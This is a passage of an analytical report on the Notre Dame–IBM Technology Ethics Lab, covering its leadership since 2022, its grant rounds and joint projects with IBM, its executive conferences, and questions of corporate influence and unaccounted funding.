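The Lab's grantees own their work and must release it openly, which is a good safeguard against a sponsor suppressing unfavorable results. By contrast, Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that academics who worked with Meta on the 2020 election needed the company's approval for every experimental design, and that the project's outside observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

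IBM's funding is also public, since the Lab's name includes the company's. This addresses the complaint about undisclosed ties, at least for readers who know that the Lab paid for the work. Abdalla and Abdalla would still object, because they think disclosure only shows that a conflict exists.

Notre Dame's three seats, half of the committee, are another protection. Abdalla and Abdalla cite the Partnership on AI, which IBM helped found in 2016, as a body whose nonprofit members complained that they had no power. Notre Dame does have power in the Lab, if its members are willing to use it against a funder.

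The first round of grants is the best evidence that IBM tolerated research that could be awkward for it. Besides the model law on data loyalty, the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab funded a team from ETPL.Asia to draft legislation on "information fiduciaries", companies with a legal duty to the people whose data they hold. Another team planned to bring people affected by biometric surveillance together with regulators and technology producers to write a community-led agenda. A sponsor trying to prevent regulation would be unlikely to have chosen these projects. But the grants date from January 2022, when the Lab had a different director, so they don't show how it chooses projects now.

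None of this deals with the choice of topics. IBM has an equal say in the priorities, and applicants' proposals must fit the year's theme. None of the project titles in the 2022, 2024 and 2025 grant lists mentions IBM or an IBM product, though one from 2024 mentions ChatGPT. This is weak evidence that IBM steers the choice of topics, because few of the titles name any company and IBM sells mainly to businesses, whose systems outsiders rarely see. Still, a lab with access to IBM researchers would be unusually well placed to study IBM's products critically, and its open grants do not seem to have produced such a study.

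The Lab's recent language also fits the objection. In its latest annual report, the Lab summarised a theme of its 2025 conference, held at IBM's New York office, as "ethics must earn their keep", meaning that organisations should connect ethics to business value. Berger and her co-director, Megan McDermott, wrote in the same report that ethical and effective AI "are in fact inseparable". This may be a sensible way to persuade executives, but it leaves out the hardest cases, in which doing the right thing costs a company money and brings no return. The duty of data loyalty would create many such cases.

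An outsider could test for industrial selection only by comparing the proposals the Lab funded with those it rejected. The Lab has named the six winners of its 2025 round but has not published even the titles of the other 93 applications. Without them, an outsider could not tell whether a run of cautious projects meant that the judges avoided bolder ones or that nobody proposed any.

The critics based their arguments on other institutions. Abdalla and Abdalla wrote about IBM as a company and about bodies such as Toronto's Vector Institute, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues wrote mostly about Meta. It is unclear whether any critic has publicly challenged the Lab by name.

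## Leadership and direction since 2022

By autumn 2022 Erin Klawitter, the Lab's associate director, was speaking publicly for Notre Dame's side of the Lab. That October the university hosted a summit on the Rome Call, the statement of AI principles that IBM had signed in 2020, and planned to sign it there with seven other universities. Klawitter, who helped organise the summit, said in The Observer's *Notre Dame hosts Rome Call for AI Ethics summit* that it would help teach future researchers and policymakers "why it's important to put humans at the center" of AI. In December she and Greytok, IBM's co-director, gave the statements announcing the Lab's second round of grants. Notre Dame's own director would normally do that, so the post may have been vacant by then, although neither Notre Dame nor IBM has said so.

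### Moniz and McDermott

On 1 November 2023, Garry reported that Nuno Moniz had become the Lab's managing director. Moniz, a computer scientist with a doctorate from the University of Porto, studies machine learning, including how to detect rare events and protect private data. He kept his post as associate director of another Notre Dame laboratory. Kirsten Martin, who had succeeded McKenna as director of ND-TEC, was leaving that job, and Meghan Sullivan, who ran the university's Institute for Advanced Study, became acting director. Moniz reported to Sullivan.

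Notre Dame advertised for a new director in February 2025, fifteen months after appointing Moniz, and does not appear to have explained the change. Moniz continued to work on research projects with IBM.

Megan McDermott succeeded him. According to Walton, in *Megan McDermott joins ND–IBM Tech Ethics Lab as new Notre Dame director*, she had spent nearly four years at Notre Dame's Pulte Institute for Global Development, where she helped put research to practical use. She has a master's degree in anthropology and development management. Walton's announcement is undated, but McDermott probably started between the spring and autumn of 2025, because the university stopped taking applications on 23 February 2025 and she co-wrote an analysis of the Lab's conference that October.

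The job notice required five years in corporate administration or leadership. Walton mentioned McDermott's work in education, human rights and healthcare but no corporate post, so the university seems to have applied that requirement loosely. Walton described duties that match the notice, namely planning, coordinating faculty and students, and dealing with Sara Berger, IBM's director. McDermott said technology is "deeply embedded in cultural values, power dynamics, and human relationships", which is close to what Renieris had meant by relational ethics.

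### The move to a wider ethics institute

On 25 July 2024 the University of Notre Dame turned the Institute for Advanced Study, founded in 2008, into the Institute for Ethics and the Common Good (ECG) and made the Lab "a key element" of it. Sullivan directs ECG and the Ethics Initiative, the university-wide programme that ECG supports.

Until then the Lab had been the applied arm of a centre devoted to technology. ECG houses both the Lab and a new centre for virtue ethics, and the institute also planned to work on environmental ethics and the ethics of business and government. The university did not mention ND-TEC in the announcement or explain how it would relate to the Lab.

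The move gave the Lab a larger staff to draw on and a place in one of the university's main strategic plans. It also tied the Lab more closely to Notre Dame's priorities, which include becoming a leading place to study ethics and hiring more people to study it. Serving those priorities gave the Lab a reason to spend more of its money on campus, which it did after 2024.

### Larger grants to fewer teams

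In its second call for proposals, the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab replaced the six broad themes of the first with a single topic, "Auditing AI". Such an audit checks whether an AI system is accurate, fair and safe enough for its purpose. On 15 December 2022 the Lab awarded more than $930,000 to 19 projects. The teams came from nine countries and planned training modules, audit frameworks and trial versions of software tools. They looked at AI in schools, medicine, hiring and social services.

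The average grant was about $49,000, compared with $19,000 in the first round, which is enough to pay for a serious small study. The results were slow to appear in one place. The teams were due to finish in 2023, but in April 2024 the Lab still said it would link to their work "in the coming months", a phrase it had also used about the first round.

The third call dealt with large-scale models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of data, such as those behind chatbots. In April 2024, the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab chose 17 projects and gave them a total of $942,117. This was its most international group of winners, with lead investigators at 12 of the projects working outside the United States, in countries including Nigeria, Colombia, India and Croatia. One team planned a search tool for the records of Colombia's truth commission, and another studied how to make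 a language model forget particular information without retraining it from scratch.

The Lab also matched each winning team with a Notre Dame faculty member for the first time. It made at least one match after choosing the winners, since it described an Indian team's partner as "yet to be named". Moniz may have joined his two projects this way.

The next round required applicants to have a partner. Its question was how to design safe and ethical collaboration between people and AI (Walton, 2024, *ND-IBM Technology Ethics Lab Opens 2024-2025 Call for Proposals*). In January 2025, six of the 99 applicants won a total of $345,000.

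In one of the six projects, Amy Pavel's team worked on AI tools that describe pictures to blind people, who often cannot check whether a description is right. The team's system compares several descriptions of the same picture and highlights where they differ, because a detail that changes between descriptions is less likely to be reliable. According to the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab, people using the system found five times as many errors as they did with a single description. The system cannot reveal a mistake that every description repeats.

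When the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab announced the six winners, it said the smaller number "signals a shift in the strategy" towards other collaborations. It expected these collaborations to have the greatest impact "over the next five years", roughly the rest of IBM's ten-year commitment.

### The 2026 call on workers and agentic AI

The 2026 call concerned the dignity and agency of workers as companies adopt agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks and make decisions over many steps with little human direction. The Lab split the competition into two phases. In the first, a team could receive up to $20,000 to design a study over four months. Teams that did this successfully could then apply for up to $100,000 to carry out the study over a year.

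Paying for the design first is a sensible way to avoid spending a large sum on a weak study. But the Lab received only ten proposals, a tenth of the previous year's number, from eight institutions. It has not explained the drop. The narrower theme, the small first payment and less publicity could each account for some of it.

Five of the ten proposals won first-phase money:

- Paul Leonardi is studying firms that ask workers to put their expertise into AI products that may later change or replace their jobs.
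- Aruna Ranganathan, after eight months of fieldwork, found that AI tools often lead people to take on more work voluntarily, and wants to test ways for organisations to prevent this.
- Yong Suk Lee and Christopher Mills are measuring which tasks AI takes over, assists or moves to someone else, and how that affects the meaning people find in their work.
- Heng Xu, Cam Kormylo and Nan Zhang argue that AI agents should offer people options and leave the choice to them.
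- Greg Robson, Andrew Bailey and Justin Tosi are examining what creative workers and their audiences lose when AI does part of the work.

Leonardi's project is closer to IBM's business than most of the Lab's grants, because IBM sells both consulting services and software and could turn one into the other in the way he describes. However, his pilot fieldwork was at a digital marketing firm.

Notre Dame researchers lead or co-lead three of the five projects, compared with two of the six in the 2025 round. Lee was also listed as one of the Lab's administrators in January 2025. Only one of the five teams includes an investigator based abroad.

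Second-phase proposals were due in August 2026, and the Lab does not appear to have announced any winners by early December. If all five teams received the maximum, the second phase would cost $500,000 and reverse much of the fall in grant spending since 2024.

### Research with IBM's own staff

The Lab's planned collaborations included joint projects between Notre Dame faculty and IBM researchers. The University of Notre Dame announced ten such projects on 15 May 2024, with almost $300,000 in funding. The Lab now puts the number at eleven for the same sum, presumably because it has added one. Ten faculty members and 15 IBM researchers took part, and most of the projects dealt with large language models.

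By the Lab's count, the projects had produced 21 papers and five open tools, benchmarks or datasets by its 2025–26 annual report. That is a lot for $300,000, probably because IBM and Notre Dame were already paying most of the people involved. The Lab has published much less about its first two grant rounds.

Moniz worked on four of the eleven projects and Berger on one. The Lab has not described how it chose the projects, so it is unclear whether either had a say in funding their own research.

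#### BenchmarkCards

Moniz and two IBM researchers, Michael Hind and Elizabeth Daly, worked on documenting benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, usually a set of questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Developers have produced many benchmarks and do not all describe them in the same way. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot treats patients fairly might find several "fairness" benchmarks and have no easy way to tell which kinds of unfairness each one covers.

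The project developed a standard form, the BenchmarkCard. According to the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Collaborative Projects*, the card records a benchmark's properties, including its biases and evaluation method. The team also set out to build a public database of cards so that developers could search for and compare benchmarks before choosing one. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted a paper on the cards in 2025.

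A card does not fix a bad benchmark, and the database will be useful only if people fill in the forms honestly and keep them up to date. Still, the project is close to the concrete model for other organisations to copy that the founders promised in 2020. It has also helped IBM commercially. The Lab lists a new risk evaluation engine for watsonx.governance as one of the project's results, and IBM sells that software to companies to manage the risks of their AI systems. The same research can benefit both the public and IBM, but IBM has an obvious reason to prefer projects that improve its products.

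#### The return on investment of AI ethics

Nicholas Berente, who teaches information technology and business analytics at Notre Dame, worked with IBM's Francesca Rossi, Heather Domin and Brian Goehring on a framework for what a company gets back from spending on AI ethics. Marianna Ganapini, a winner in the Lab's first grant round, joined them. They presented a paper on the framework in January 2024, months before the Lab launched the joint projects and this funding began.

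Their framework covers three kinds of return. Economic returns include money earned or saved, for example by avoiding a fine. A company may also gain in reputation if customers or investors trust it more. The third kind is capability, meaning skills and systems that the company can reuse. For example, a bank that builds a system to track the data behind its lending software and check for bias might later use the same records to find ordinary errors, a benefit that counting only avoided fines would miss.

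This could help an ethics officer to defend a budget. The numbers are hard to work out, though, because nobody can easily observe a scandal that a safeguard prevented, or separate the safeguard's effect on a company's reputation from the effects of everything else the company did. In its study for the Lab, BABL AI had found that organisations had not yet developed ways to measure whether their AI governance worked. Until they do, they will have to guess at much of the return on their AI governance.

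### Program chairs

In August 2025 the Lab began to fund Notre Dame professors as program chairs for renewable three-year terms. Walton's *Meng Jiang, Paul Scherz, and Tim Weninger named ND–IBM Tech Ethics Lab* reported that the three professors would each receive $100,000 a year to develop a research programme in technology and ethics. According to the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab Program Chairs*, the chairs also receive extra summer salary and can spend the research money on junior researchers, conferences, courses or data. The leaders of the Ethics Initiative approve their plans.

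Jiang, a computer scientist, started a programme in his first year in which students and faculty build datasets for research on technology ethics. Weninger, also a computer scientist, began several projects with IBM and formed research partnerships with Deloitte and the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Scherz, a theologian, co-led work on a book on AI and human agency for a Vatican working group and addressed the American Catholic bishops.

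Scherz's work in particular draws on what a Catholic university can offer that IBM cannot. But the chairs are expensive by the Lab's standards. Together, the three professors receive $300,000 a year before summer salary, nearly as much as the six winning teams shared in 2025, and they do not have to compete for it again each year. Scherz was also the Notre Dame partner on two of those six teams.

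A long commitment lets researchers take on harder subjects than a one-year grant allows. It also means less of the Lab's research comes from people outside Notre Dame and IBM, who can criticise either institution without worrying about their employer.

### Executives and the business case

The Lab had been courting senior executives since at least 2024. That year the consultancy Oxford Economics interviewed 15 of them in collaboration with the Lab. In November the Lab brought others to campus for an event on AI in finance that included Berente's project. According to the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab draws industry leaders to campus*, IBM's chief financial officer, Jim Kavanaugh, gave the opening address and recommended regulating "the risk, not the algorithms". Such rules would restrict particular uses of AI more than the technology itself,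 which would suit IBM because it sells the technology.

The Lab's main event for executives is Raise the Bar, a yearly conference first held on 29 and 30 October 2025 at IBM's office in New York. Nearly 200 senior people from business, technology and academia attended. The first day was for discussion and the second for turning ideas into action. *Raise the Bar 2025*, the Lab's summary of the event, covers trust, reliability, the role of people and the claim that ethics must prove its practical value.

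*Raise the Bar 2025*, a longer analysis by Berger and McDermott, supported the claim about ethics with two figures from an IBM study. Companies that invest more in AI ethics had operating profits up to 30% higher than their competitors', yet 53% of executives thought their own AI ethics bodies were ineffective. Berger and McDermott attributed the contrast to culture and incentives, which they considered more important than written principles.

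They did not discuss a simpler explanation, which is that profitable companies have more money to spend on everything, including ethics. The 30% figure therefore does not show that ethics raised anyone's profits. If most of the ethics bodies are ineffective, they are less likely to have caused the difference. IBM also sells AI governance software and benefits when customers believe that governance pays.

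The rest of the analysis is more demanding of companies. When the organisers asked the audience who was accountable for responsible AI at their organisations, the most common answer was "everyone". Berger and McDermott repeated a participant's doubt that anyone was accountable in that case. They wrote that accountability requires power and often a budget, and that companies should consider whose risks they are willing to take. They described compliance with the law as the minimum standard and ethical action as the highest.

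They also wrote in the annual report that the conference discussions were "directly informing our research agenda". Executives can tell researchers which problems come up in practice, but the people most affected by a company's AI may see different ones. The Lab planned a second conference, on agentic AI and the future of work, for 28 and 29 October 2026 at the same office. Neither founder appears to have published an account of it.

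In July 2026, the Lab sought out less senior employees when it held two workshops in New York with the nonprofit All Tech Is Human. All Tech Is Human's *The Agentic Shift* describes a plan to bring together 50 mid-level professionals on the first day and 20 to 30 senior executives on the second. Both groups answered matching questions about AI at work.

Husler reported in *'Invisible work' of AI falls disproportionately to middle managers, women* that adopting AI had created tasks that appear in few job descriptions, such as checking AI output and training colleagues. The researchers called this "glue work", and middle managers often said they did it. Executives, however, wondered whether they would still need middle managers, though they also worried about losing the mentoring and training through which people learn their jobs.

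The headline on Husler's article overstates the evidence. Only some participants said that the extra work fell mainly on women, and people who volunteer for a workshop on AI in New York may not be typical of workers elsewhere. The workshops were still a useful guide to what a larger study should measure, and the Lab published the results in September, only two months after holding them.

### Adding up the awards

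The sums that the Lab and the university have announced since 2022 come to about $3.7 million.

| Award | Announced | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call for proposals | January 2022 | 26 or 27 projects | Over $500,000 |
| Auditing AI | December 2022 | 19 projects | Over $930,000 |
| Large-scale models | April 2024 | 17 projects | $942,117 |
| Joint projects with IBM | May 2024 | 10 or 11 projects | Almost $300,000 |
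| Human–AI collaboration | January 2025 | 6 projects | $345,000 |
| Program chairs | August 2025 | 3 professors | $600,000 for the first two years |
| Workers and agentic AI, first phase | 2026 | 5 projects | Up to $100,000 |

If IBM's $20 million were spread evenly over ten years from the launch, about $12.9 million would have been due by early December 2026. The announced awards equal about 29% of that amount, which leaves roughly $9 million.

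Some of the difference must have gone on things whose cost the Lab has not published. It has paid staff since 2021 and has held conferences on campus and in New York. Walton, in *2025-2026 Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab Fellows announced*, reported that the Lab chose five graduate fellows for 2025–26. It chose six for the following year, and it sends some fellows to IBM for the summer. The Lab's *Projects* also lists a programme that works with local organisations around South Bend and a share of the funding for the Pulitzer Center's training in reporting on AI. The MacArthur and Ford foundations also helped fund that training, which reached nearly 3,000 journalists in seven languages.

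These costs could account for several million dollars over six years, but probably not for the whole gap unless the staff was large. IBM may have agreed to pay more in the later years, or the university may be holding money in reserve for them. IBM may also count its researchers' time towards the $20 million, in which case part of its contribution would never appear as a grant. The remaining gap therefore doesn't show that the Lab wasted money or that IBM failed to pay. The gap could also be larger than $9 million, because the university may be paying for the program chairs from other funds and some grant recipients may claim back less than their full award.
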